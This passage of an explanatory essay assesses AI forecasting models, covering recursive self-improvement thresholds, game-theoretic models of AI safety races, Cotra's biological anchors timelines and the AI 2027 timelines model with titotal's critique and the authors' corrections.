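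In the Forethought model, enough copies of a mediocre AI can replace a brilliant one. Tadepalli made a deeper change by dividing research into tasks that AI can do and tasks that only humans can do. Software progress then increases both efficiency, meaning how much research a unit of compute yields on automated tasks, and capability, meaning the share of tasks that AI can do. Each has its own version of r, and growth runs away only if both exceed 1. If only efficiency improves, the remaining human tasks limit progress, and if only capability improves, the same compute has to cover more and more tasks.

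Tadepalli's central estimates are 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability. Both conditions hold in 49% of simulated draws, but Tadepalli declines to treat that share as a probability. Efficiency is the lower of the two in 80% of draws, which is a more robust result. Of the six uncertain inputs, the rate of efficiency progress alone accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether growth runs away. This version keeps the threshold of 1, but as a pair of conditions. It leaves out compute for experiments, so it doesn't address the elasticity problem.

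In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) apply the same threshold to AI that hasn't yet taken over research. They multiply the strengths of the links around each loop and add up the results. If the total is above 1, progress accelerates without any extra people or compute. On their rough calibration, a one-point rise on an index of AI capabilities would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive for the loop to sustain itself. Since coding agents appeared, a one-point rise has made research only about 9% more productive, though that figure has been increasing. Cunningham and colleagues also warn that a loop can pass the threshold and fall back. If AI speeds up work on one part of the training process and not another, the neglected part eventually becomes a bottleneck and the acceleration ends.

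### How much the simulation adds

Soon after the Forethought paper came out, one reader objected that its length, statistics and simulation made it look more rigorous than its inputs justified. The clearest example is the ceiling, which the paper estimates by multiplying together guesses about how far human learning falls short of the best possible learning. One guess, for fundamental improvements to the brain's learning algorithm, is "maybe 3-30X". The reader asked why it shouldn't be 300, or three million.

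Davidson agreed that this part was especially ungrounded, and removed the word "exactly" from the paper's description of what it would work out. He defended the simulation because it lets other people see and change the assumptions, and this defence has some force. When he reran the model with the upper limit on improvements over the brain a million times higher, the chance of three years' progress in one year hardly changed, but the chance of ten years' progress in one year rose by about ten percentage points, so readers can see which result depends on the limit. But the simulation provides no evidence about what the limit is, and someone who sees only "20%" could easily think that it does.

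### Does faster research lead to superintelligence?

Davidson and Houlden represent AI's abilities with a single number that measures how good it is at AI research. They also expect that after three years' worth of progress in a single year, AI would be "significantly superhuman in many broad domains". This is a separate assumption that the equations don't establish, and Reed (2026) argues against it in *The Goodhart Singularity*.

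Reed argues that AI gets good at what it can practise, and that AI companies lack the data for it to practise most things. Programming is an exception because the written record of programming is the work itself. For most other jobs, the record consists of descriptions and advice, and learning to write convincing advice about a board game doesn't teach an AI to win it. Using data more efficiently doesn't help if the relevant data doesn't exist.

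Simulated practice has limits too, according to Reed, because an AI that has never done a job can't tell whether it is improving at it. Even in programming, software maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on one well-known test. In other fields, success depends on what customers, voters or opponents choose to do, and nobody knows that until the AI is working among them. Automated researchers confined to a data centre would therefore keep improving at tests without getting much better at running a company or designing a drone.

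Reed admits that part of this is a guess. The argument is also strongest for an isolated AI. A company that sells AI agents to many businesses gathers some of the missing experience from their use, so the brake weakens as deployment speeds up. Even if Reed is right, the threshold stays where it is, though crossing it means something different. Cunningham and colleagues put the same idea into equations by separating "narrow" capabilities, which help with AI research, from "broad" ones, which matter to the economy. Only the narrow ones enter the condition for acceleration, so software can take off while everything else improves at a modest pace. They think such a takeoff could also cover other work that is easy to check, including much of mathematics.

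### A race with a price on safety

Turning points can also arise from how competitors react to one another. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ. It then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that ruins everyone.

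A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When μ is high, skill matters much more than cutting corners.

The paper looks for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing only its own. Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, not even their own. All n teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety slightly gains a slightly better chance of replacing a rival's success with its own, but it also runs a greater risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ ÷ (e × n), which gives

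chance of disaster = 1 − μ ÷ (e × n)

or zero if μ is at least e × n.

If every team knows every team's capability, the second-place team can overtake the leader only if its safety level is lower than the leader's by more than the gap between their capabilities. Overtaking isn't worthwhile if the leader's safety level is at most the gap divided by the enmity, e. A leader who is only just ahead therefore has to choose a low safety level to stay ahead. With a gap of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%.

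In between is the case where each team knows only its own capability. The paper gives a formula for each case, and setting μ to 2 and e to 1 produces these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

In this model, more teams and more knowledge generally make disaster more likely, but there are exceptions. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many competitors. Adding teams can therefore reduce the risk. With μ at 5 and e at 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts it from 3% to 1.3%. More knowledge can also be safer. With two teams and both μ and e at 0.5, the risk is 78% when teams know only their own capability and 67% when they also know their rivals'.

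The conflict between safety and speed is an assumption of the model, since the score subtracts one from the other, so it is unsurprising that hostile teams take more risks. The finding that teams would be safer if they knew less is a real result, because nothing in the set-up makes it obvious. Like Schelling's, it is a how-possibly result, and it refutes the natural belief that openness about capabilities must reduce danger.

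### Which lessons survive

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop that assumption, which makes their paper a direct robustness test. In their version two states compete, and each state's performance k is again its capability minus its safety, but luck plays a part:

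chance that state 1 wins = e^(m×k₁) ÷ (e^(m×k₁) + e^(m×k₂))

In this formula, e is the mathematical constant (about 2.718), not enmity, and m is the decisiveness of the race. A state that leads by 0.2 wins 55% of the time if m is 1, 73% if m is 5 and 98% if m is 20. As m grows without limit, the model approaches the original one.

Two of the original lessons hold for any amount of luck: greater enmity never makes states safer, and states that know nobody's capability are never in more danger than states that know only their own. The comparison between private and public knowledge, however, depends on luck. In the paper's main example, which has high enmity, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge if m is above 6 and safer if m is below 6. When capabilities are public, some states learn that they are too far apart for racing to be worthwhile, and others learn that they are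 nearly level. The second effect is stronger when small leads are decisive. The first is stronger when luck matters more, because the leader then gains little by cutting corners against a close rival. So the race has a turning point too, which the original model could not have shown because it describes only a perfectly decisive race.

The model has only two states, so it doesn't test the lesson about the number of teams. Emery-Xu and colleagues did test what happens if the loser's precautions also affect the overall risk, as they would if both sides ran dangerous trials. Risk goes up, because each state bears the whole burden of its own caution but gets only part of the benefit.

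Four historical cases illustrate the model, one for each combination of public or private knowledge and a small or large gap. In the late 1950s, for instance, the Soviet Union boasted of missiles it didn't have. The United States could not see the real numbers, believed it was far behind and built rapidly. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. This fits the model's account of a state that thinks it is lagging and can't check. But the cases were chosen to fit the four combinations, and nobody can measure m or enmity for any of them, so they show how to apply the model but don't confirm it.

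The original model also assumes that each team chooses once and never responds to the others. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) instead analyses two firms that can change speed at any time, with a risk of disaster whenever the best AI gets ahead of what safety research can handle. In one equilibrium, firms that are level with each other both pause if they are only slightly past the safe point and race if they are far beyond it. A model in which nobody can respond to a rival has no equivalent turning point. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports that in a two-firm model of this kind by Fudenberg and Koh, hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain. A firm that holds back only while its rival does must be able to see what the rival is doing. Ignorance looks protective in the original model partly because its teams cannot make their restraint depend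 on each other's.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) adds a little evidence about how people behave. Volunteers played a simplified AI race in which they chose between safe and unsafe development. Players who were behind chose the unsafe option more often, and players responded to their opponents' earlier choices. The first finding fits the race models, in which the weaker side takes the greater risks. The second suggests that models with repeated choices are closer to real behaviour than those with a single choice, though volunteers in a game have much less at stake than a company or a government.

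The original race model is therefore a poor guide, on its own, to whether AI companies should have to disclose their capabilities. The answer depends on how decisive a small lead would be and whether the companies can hold back in response to one another, and the model makes fixed assumptions about both. Its case for reducing enmity, for example through joint projects or shared discoveries, is stronger because it doesn't depend on how much luck affects the race or what the competitors know.

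## Can a model set useful bounds on a date it gets wrong?

Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a draft report for Open Philanthropy, was for several years the most prominent attempt to calculate when transformative AI would arrive. It gave a median date of about 2050. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten, that date no longer seems plausible, and most current estimates fall between the late 2020s and the 2040s. Transformative AI hasn't arrived, so we can't check the date yet, but we can now check many of the numbers used to calculate it.

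### From brains to a date

Cotra first asked how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI with the algorithms of 2020. Nobody had trained one, so she turned to biology for comparisons, which she called anchors.

The lowest anchor is a human lifetime. If a brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, it performs 10²⁴ in the billion seconds before a person turns 32. Cotra multiplied this by 1,000, partly because AI needs far more data than a child does. The highest anchor is evolution. Animals have had neurons for about 10¹⁶ seconds, and she guessed that all the animals alive at a typical moment, most of them with nervous systems no larger than a nematode worm's, together performed 10²⁵ operations per second. Multiplying the two gives 10⁴¹ operations.

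Three anchors in between assume a neural network of the familiar kind that uses ten times as much computation per second as a brain. They differ in horizon, which is roughly how much experience the AI has to go through before it gets one useful piece of feedback. Guessing the next word takes about a second, while learning to run a business might take years per attempt. With the medium horizon, a typical attempt lasts 8.8 hours, or about 32,000 seconds, and Cotra's figures imply roughly 10¹⁴ attempts:

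10¹⁶ operations per second × 32,000 seconds × 10¹⁴ attempts ≈ 3 × 10³⁰⁺⁴ operations

The genome anchor also assumes long attempts, but far fewer of them, because the AI would have only as many adjustable values as the human genome has bytes (750 million).

| Anchor | Median requirement, in operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon (seconds to minutes) | 10³¹ | 20% |
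| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon (minutes to days) | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon (hours to decades) | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any of these | – | 10% |

Cotra raised the lifetime figure from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ FLOP after giving less weight to amounts of compute that companies could already afford. She assigned the last 10% of the weight to no transformative AI this century. If we add up the weights starting with the anchor that needs the least compute, we reach half in the middle of the medium-horizon anchor, so 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP is a fair midpoint for the whole range.

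The second half of the method projects when someone could afford the required computation. Hardware gets cheaper, companies spend more, and better algorithms reduce the amount of computation needed. Cotra assumed a billion-dollar training run by 2025, with spending then doubling every two and a half years until it reached 1% of the leading economy's output. She also assumed that better algorithms would halve the requirement every two to three years. Each possible requirement then becomes affordable at some date, and the weight on that requirement gives the probability of that date. Cotra's *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* gives the result as about a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and a median of about 2050. By the time of that update, in 2022, she had moved her own median earlier, to 2040.

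### Yudkowsky's objection and Karnofsky's bounds

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, attacked the whole approach through a series of imaginary conversations, the first set in 1988 with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who had predicted human-level AI by about 2010. Yudkowsky's main objection is that brains and AI systems use computation differently, so we can learn very little about how much one needs from how much the other needs. He expected researchers to succeed by some route that nobody yet knew. If they succeeded as early as 2025, it might be by a known route, but then Cotra's model would be wrong too. He also noticed that 2050 was exactly 30 years away, where AI forecasts always land according to a half-serious rule called Platt's law, and he suspected that the model had enough adjustable inputs to produce that answer.

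In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Holden Karnofsky, one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, agrees with most of the criticisms he has heard of the biological anchors report. He accepts that its method treats computation as the only serious obstacle and is based on one enormous training run, and that transformative AI almost certainly won't come about that way. He uses the report to decide which probabilities a reasonable person could defend.

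| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's estimate | Range he could sympathise with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | at least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | about 67% | 33% to 90% |

His reason for 2060 was that by then companies could afford training runs about as large as anyone could imagine needing, and would have had 40 years to solve everything else. By 2100 they could afford to repeat all the computation that animal brains performed during evolution. For 2036, he thought every known route to transformative AI required several uncertain things to go right.

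Ranges this wide can still be informative if they exclude something people believe. Even a 10% chance of transformative AI within 15 years conflicts with what many people assumed at the time, which was that it was too remote to think about. The upper end of the 2036 range also excluded the view of several people Karnofsky knew, who thought transformative AI more likely than not within 15 years.

### Why the late bound had better support

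A bound also needs a justification that holds even if the details of the model are wrong. This is much harder to give for an earliest plausible date than for a latest one. The argument for a latest date only has to identify one method that would work. If researchers find an easier method first, transformative AI comes sooner and the bound still holds. The argument for an earliest date has to show that no easier method exists.

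Yudkowsky objected to the late bound on the grounds that the computation-heavy method might not work at all. He suspected that a scaled-up version of the language model GPT-3 would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level. The bound does depend on the method working, but Cotra had already given reasons to think it probably would. AlphaStar, an AI that plays the strategy game StarCraft, took about 10²³ operations to train, which is less than a second's worth of computation by all the animals of the past. Yet it was far more capable than the first animals with neurons. She put the chance that even evolution's 10⁴¹ operations would be too few at 10%, and said she could see a case for 25% but not for 50%.

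Cotra's main evidence against very early dates was that no company had yet trained a transformative AI. AlphaStar cost about $1 million to train, and if a few times that much were enough, some company would probably have done it already. So she ruled out training requirements below 10²³ FLOP and treated those up to 10²⁷ as less likely, especially the lowest ones. This is reasonable, but it covers only the bottom of a range that goes up to 10⁴¹. Requirements above 10²⁷ come within reach as budgets grow and algorithms improve. For them, the early bound depended on a forecast of algorithmic progress, the part of the model that Cotra had studied least.

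Ajeya Cotra tested her biological anchors model with different settings. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* lists a median of 2090 with conservative assumptions and 2040 with aggressive ones. Many current estimates are earlier than 2040, so that range was too narrow on the early side. Nobody can yet say whether it was wide enough on the late side.

### Checking the inputs

Cotra's most important premise, that AI would keep improving as companies trained it with more computation, has held up well. Yudkowsky was right that 2050 was too late, but he thought the more likely reason would be a shift to a new paradigm, and *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds no such shift so far. Companies have gone far beyond GPT-3 with descendants of the same methods, adding a good deal of reinforcement learning.

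The retrospective also compares the report's assumptions with data for 2020 to 2025 from the research group Epoch AI. Cotra was close on spending and hardware prices. Her largest error was in algorithmic progress. She assumed algorithms would become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, but Epoch AI's figure is 3 times.

Cotra's figure came mainly from one paper on image recognition, which found that the best system of 2019 needed 44 times less computation than the 2012 system AlexNet to do equally well, a gain of about 1.7 times a year. She lowered this rate because researchers can aim directly at an image benchmark, whereas no benchmark exists for transforming the world. She acknowledged that she had spent less time on this than on any other part of the model. Her adjustment was sensible on its face, but it went in the wrong direction. Matching AlexNet was an old and fairly easy goal,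 and later research found much faster gains on harder ones.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the rate higher still. They combined 38 benchmarks into a single capability score, C, and related it to training computation, F:

C = k × ln(F) + b

Here k is how much capability increases with extra computation, and b represents the quality of the algorithms. Comparing models of different sizes that Meta trained with the same recipe gives an estimate of 0.168 for k. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Getting the same improvement from computation alone would require multiplying the amount of computation by e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six, each year.

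The gain could be anywhere from nothing to fiftyfold a year, depending on which family of models k comes from. The equation also assumes that a better algorithm helps equally at every scale, which is probably false. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson 2026) gives an invented example of a technique that saves about 10% in a small training run but makes a large one four times as efficient. If many techniques are like that, there is no single rate of algorithmic progress to put into a model like Cotra's.

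Evidence from inside Anthropic also suggests that her rate was too low. Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithms have contributed most of the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. The billion dollars for Cotra's training run would have bought that many operations even at 2020 prices, so at Anthropic, at least, unexpectedly large training runs can't explain why progress was faster than her report predicted. Kaplan adds that outsiders have usually overestimated the computation used to train Claude. Overestimating computation means crediting it with gains that came from algorithms, so outside estimates of algorithmic progress may be too low.

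The rate also determines how far AI has come on Cotra's scale. At her rate of 1.3, a training run of 10²⁶ operations in 2026 is equivalent to about 5 × 10²⁶ operations with 2020 algorithms, which is short of every anchor. At a rate of 3, it is equivalent to 7 × 10²⁸, which is past the lifetime anchor. At a rate of 6, it is equivalent to 5 × 10³⁰, about half of the short-horizon anchor.

According to the retrospective, the short-horizon anchor is already refuted, because AI can do tasks that take people hours and still isn't transformative. This confuses the length of a task with Cotra's horizon, which is how long the AI must practise to get one useful piece of feedback. An AI that learned from short exercises may be able to do long tasks. Cotra took seriously the idea that learning to predict the next word would account for most of the compute used in training. If the figures above are roughly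 right, most Claude models have not had enough training to test this anchor.

### Rerunning the projection

A simplified version of the second half of Cotra's model shows how much the algorithmic rate matters. Let *a* be the yearly gain from algorithms and *c* the yearly growth in the computation that goes into the largest training run:

years to wait = log(requirement ÷ largest run in 2020) ÷ log(a × c)

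The compute requirement is set at its midpoint, 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, and the largest training run in 2020, GPT-3, used roughly 10²³ FLOP. With *a* at 1.3, the formula gives Cotra's median of 2050 if *c* is 1.86. This value of *c* is well below the growth of recent years because Cotra expected spending to rise more slowly after 2025.

| Gain from algorithms per year (a) | Growth in computation per year (c) | Date |
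|---|---|---|
| 1.3 (Cotra) | 1.86 | 2050 |
| 1.7 (the image-recognition paper) | 1.86 | 2043 |
| 3 (Epoch AI) | 1.86 | 2035 |
| 6 (Ho and colleagues) | 1.86 | 2031 |
| 1.3 (Cotra) | 3.6 (Epoch AI) | 2037 |
| 3 (Epoch AI) | 3.6 (Epoch AI) | 2031 |

Cotra lowered the paper's rate of algorithmic progress, which delayed the date by seven years. Replacing her rate with Epoch AI's brings the date forward by 15 years. In this version of the model, a tenfold change in the requirement moves the date by only 2.6 years, so her error about algorithms had the same effect as overestimating the requirement by a factor of about 400,000.

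More elaborate models give similar results. In 2023 Davidson published a successor to Cotra's model that allowed for AI speeding up its own development. Its median date was 2043. When John Crox put Epoch AI's figures into that model in 2025, it gave 2030.

*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* pointed out that Cotra had spent most of her time on the requirement. Her estimates for it covered more than 20 orders of magnitude, but she entered the rates of progress as single values, so her probabilities left out the uncertainty that turned out to matter most. Marius Hobbhahn, who later co-founded the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, made this criticism in 2022 and correctly guessed that algorithms would improve faster than she had assumed.

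The corrected dates are not precise either. If *c* stays at 1.86, the range that Ho and colleagues give for algorithmic progress produces dates from 2026 to 2063. Hindsight could also bias the correction, because a critic who already expects 2030 can look for whichever input produces it. Faster growth in computation would have brought the date forward to 2037 by itself, so the late date alone doesn't reveal which input was wrong. Critics could find out because Cotra, unlike someone who simply guessed 2050, had stated each input separately, and other researchers later measured those inputs for their own reasons.

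This kind of repair works only for quantities in the model. If transformative AI comes from a method for which training computation hardly matters, as Yudkowsky expected, no value of *a* or *c* will fix the model. Even then, Karnofsky's late bound could still be right.

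## How has the AI 2027 timelines model fared against events?

The timelines model behind *AI 2027* is easier to check than Cotra's, because it extrapolates a quantity that METR measures every few months. Its code contained errors that moved its dates by months, and correcting all its known flaws pushed one of its median dates back by more than two years. Yet by November 2026 its authors expected roughly the dates that the uncorrected version had given.

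### How the April 2025 model worked

The model forecasts when a superhuman coder will arrive. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defines this as an AI that does the coding work of AI research 30 times as fast as a company's best engineer. The company must also be able to run 30 times as many copies of it as it has research engineers, using 5% of its computing budget. This milestone is somewhat stricter than Automated Coder, which the group adopted later.

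The simpler of their two methods extends METR's time horizons. It starts with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which in March 2025 could do tasks of about 15 minutes with 80% success. The forecasters then estimated what time horizon a superhuman coder needs and how fast the horizon grows. The ranges in brackets are 80% intervals.

| Input | Lifland | Jurkovic |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon needed | 10 years (1 month to 1,200 years) | 1.5 months (16 hours to 2 years) |
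| First doubling time | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) |
| Chance that every doubling takes equally long (exponential) | 45% | 50% |
| Chance that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last (superexponential) | 45% | 40% |
| Chance that each doubling takes 10% more time (subexponential) | 10% | 10% |

Horizons are measured in working time, so a one-year horizon is 2,000 hours. Lifland's threshold is so long because it applies to METR's own tasks, timed with METR's human testers. He thought a six-month horizon would be enough on real work timed with the best engineers.

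If the doubling time stays constant, the ten doublings to Jurkovic's threshold take 45 months, until December 2028, and the little over 16 doublings to Lifland's take until spring 2031. The model then moves these dates earlier because AI speeds up AI research before it can take over that research. Lifland's median estimate was that a superhuman coder would make algorithmic progress 8.5 times as fast, and the simulation gradually raises the speed-up towards that level. It also adds about four months for making the AI cheap and fast enough, and subtracts about one because companies have better models than they have released.

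Lifland put more weight on the second method. It starts with the date when AI matches the best humans on RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning engineering tasks. It then adds estimates of how long AI will take to close the remaining gaps, such as those in handling large codebases and working without feedback.

The first method gave both forecasters a median of 2027, and the second gave 2028 for Lifland and 2027 for Jurkovic. After allowing for everything outside the models, Lifland's median was 2030 and Jurkovic's was 2028. Three professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch had a combined median of 2033. According to *Superhuman coding in AI 2027*, the FutureSearch forecasters added about a year to their model's date because governments might intervene and leading companies might have setbacks or not make superhuman coding their top priority.

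### A curve that reaches infinity

The superexponential case has an odd property. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time, the time needed for n doublings is

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

| Doublings | Months after March 2025 | Horizon at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 15 minutes |
| 5 | 18.4 | 8 hours |
| 10 | 29.3 | 6 working weeks |
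| 16 | 36.7 | 8 working years |
| 20 | 39.5 | 131 working years |
| 40 | 44.3 | 137 million working years |

The doublings together never take more than 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months, however many there are. The horizon therefore becomes infinite in December 2028, whatever its starting value. Research speed-ups would bring that date forward.

A computational physicist who blogs as titotal pointed this out in a critique in June 2025, after the story's website had drawn nearly a million visitors. If AI in March 2025 could only do tasks that take 15 nanoseconds, it would need 36 extra doublings to reach Lifland's ten-year threshold, but on this curve those would delay that by only eight months.

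A formula can break down at extreme values and still be a good approximation in between. titotal accepted this but wanted a strong reason for choosing this particular curve, and found the forecasters' reasons weak.

One argument the forecasters gave for acceleration was that companies had been releasing models sooner after training them. titotal replied that this counts against acceleration, because it would make recent progress look faster than it was. Another argument was that METR's data showed time horizons doubling every 3.5 months since 2024, compared with every seven months since 2019. But the recent figure came from few data points, and METR had warned that the speed-up might be a one-off gain from training models to act as agents. The forecasters also thought that going from one-month to two-month tasks takes less new skill than going from one-day to two-day tasks. titotal doubted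 this, because AI learns from examples and there are far more tutorials for short jobs than for long ones. The forecasters had also mentioned, without fully endorsing, the idea that a superhuman AI should have an infinite horizon.

The 10% was also a single value with no range around it, although it was one of the most influential numbers in the model.

### Errors in the code and the graph

titotal then ran the model backwards. Its research speed-up is relative to a world without AI help, so it should never be below 1. For 2022, however, the model gave about 0.6, as if AI had been holding researchers back.

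The cause was a mistake in how the code filled in the values between today's speed-up and the one a superhuman coder would bring. With 1.1 today and 8.5 at the end, Lifland had meant to interpolate the part above 1. Halfway through, that gives

1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) = 1.87

The code interpolated the whole number instead:

√(1.1 × 8.5) = 3.06

So the simulated AI was far too helpful in the middle years, which brought the median date forward by about nine months.

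The second method's forecast depended on an upper limit for AI scores that the forecasters chose themselves. They fitted an S-shaped curve to past RE-Bench scores, set its limit at about 2.0, and found that AI would match the best humans, who score about 1.5, in 2026. They reported that changing the limit by 0.25 moved the date by only about half a year, but with a limit of 1.4, the curve would never have reached the best humans' score.

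None of this affected the results, because the simulation used dates that each forecaster had entered by hand, not the fitted curve. Lifland's 80% interval ran from September 2025 to January 2031, and Jurkovic's from August 2025 to November 2026. titotal first wrote that the write-up omitted these ranges, then withdrew that claim, but still thought readers would assume the forecast came from the fitted curve.

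The graph the public saw most didn't come from the model. It showed METR's data with a steep curve through them. In the caption, each doubling was 15% easier than the last, though the model used 10%. When new AI models landed on the curve, people on the team presented this as mild support for the forecast. Lifland later explained that he had drawn a simplified curve because he ran out of time to plot a real simulation.

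### What the authors conceded

The authors paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes and answered at length in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* in December 2025. They accepted the interpolation error, said that the RE-Bench step had basically no point, and apologised for the graph. They also reported a bug that titotal had missed. The code behind the graph made each doubling of the *logarithm* of the horizon 15% easier, so the curve rose too fast in 2025.

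Lifland had already revised the model in May 2025, mostly in response to another critic, Peter Johnson. The largest change was a more realistic treatment of diminishing returns to software research, which delayed the first method's median by 13 months. All the corrections together moved that median from August 2027 to November 2029 and cut the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. The reply calls this normal for a young field. That may be so, but anyone who relied on the published median was relying on a number that had to be corrected within eight months.

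The AI 2027 forecasters kept the superexponential curve and now think they should have given it a probability above 45%. Their main argument depends on the definition of a time horizon, which measures tasks by how long they take a human. By that definition, an AI that outperforms humans on tasks of every length has an infinite horizon. If such an AI is possible with a finite amount of effective compute, the horizon has to grow faster than exponentially at some point before reaching that level.

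This is a good argument that the curve eventually bends, but weak evidence about when. Growth could stay close to exponential until shortly before the end, though the authors think that unlikely. Lifland also tested the formula against his intuitions by estimating how hard various doublings would be, without looking at what his estimates implied. The estimates suggested that the formula speeds up too early, when horizons are still short.

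The reply answers the 15-nanosecond objection better. If doublings get easier as AI becomes more capable, anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time. An AI with a horizon of 15 nanoseconds would then start with a doubling time of 16 years, and the curve would take 163 years to reach infinity. So the formula doesn't have to give absurd results, although the published code did when only the starting value was changed.

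The two sides also disagree about whether people should base decisions on a model like this. *The practical value of flawed models*, a response to titotal, addresses that question.

### Six curves through the same data

titotal's most general point was that METR's 11 data points can't tell very different futures apart. To show this, titotal drew six curves, each with a plausible story behind it, and endorsed none of them. The authors liked this part of the critique and wrote that it would have been at home on their own blog.

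| Curve | Reaches Jurkovic's threshold | Reaches Lifland's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| The model's superexponential curve, with Jurkovic's median inputs | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| Steady growth at the fast rate of 2024–25 | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Gradual acceleration, fitted to all the data | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| Steady growth at METR's long-run rate | 2031 | 2035 |
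| Growth that levels off at a horizon of 10 hours | never | never |

Later data rule out some of these curves, but the comparison is easy to get wrong because the curves describe horizons at 80% success, while most headlines quote horizons at 50%. The gap between the two has grown. METR's 2025 report put the 50% horizon at about five times the 80% horizon. In February 2026, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 14.5 hours and an 80% horizon of 63 minutes, a ratio of about 14. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives a later METR estimate of about 12 hours for the model's 50% horizon.

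These long horizon estimates are also rough. The tasks behind the original measurements mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report*, so METR had to build harder ones. Using the new tasks, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues estimate in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the best public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours at 50% success, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

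The two fastest curves are wrong. Both required an 80% horizon of 250 working hours by mid-2026. An AI's 80% horizon can't be longer than its 50% horizon, and the longest 50% horizon in November was 27 hours.

The curve that levels off at ten hours is still possible. The 27-hour figure doesn't rule it out, because that figure is for 50% success and the curve's ceiling is for 80%. Dividing 27 hours by 14 gives an 80% horizon of about two hours, and dividing it by five gives a little over five hours, both below the ceiling. The rapid growth doesn't look like the approach to a plateau, but an S-shaped curve looks exponential until it begins to bend.

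METR's long-run rate, a doubling every seven months, is harder to judge. It would have raised the 80% horizon from 15 minutes to about 50 minutes in a year, close to the 63 minutes that METR measured. But it would have raised the 50% horizon from one hour in March 2025 to only seven hours by November 2026, about a quarter of the actual figure. The long-run rate was therefore too slow at 50% success but may still hold at 80%. The curve based on the fast rate of 2024–25 is too high at both success rates, giving 2.7 hours at 80% after a year and about 50 hours at 50% by November 2026. However, METR's estimates are uncertain and its tasks have changed, so an error of a factor of two or three isn't enough to rule that curve out. The gradually accelerating curve starts out close to the long-run trend and has not been ruled out so far.

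The data have clearly excluded two of the six curves, including the April 2025 model's own superexponential curve with median inputs. The remaining four still put the superhuman coder's arrival anywhere from 2027 to never.

### Grading the predictions for 2025

*AI 2027* also made dozens of specific predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared those for 2025 with events and concluded that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the story's pace. At that pace, 20 months of progress in the story would take about 31 months in reality. They revised the figure to about 75% in July as more data came in, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gave 70–90% in August.

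| Measure | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| OpenAI's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |
| Computing power | steady growth | mostly on pace, but probably no training run much larger than GPT-4.5's |

The largest error was in the prediction for SWE-bench Verified. The score was 72% when the story came out, and it then rose by less than a fifth of the predicted amount. Respondents to a separate survey about AI in 2025 also overestimated progress on this benchmark, expecting 88% by the end of the year when the result was 81%. They underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by a factor of about two, and *AI 2027* did better on that measure.

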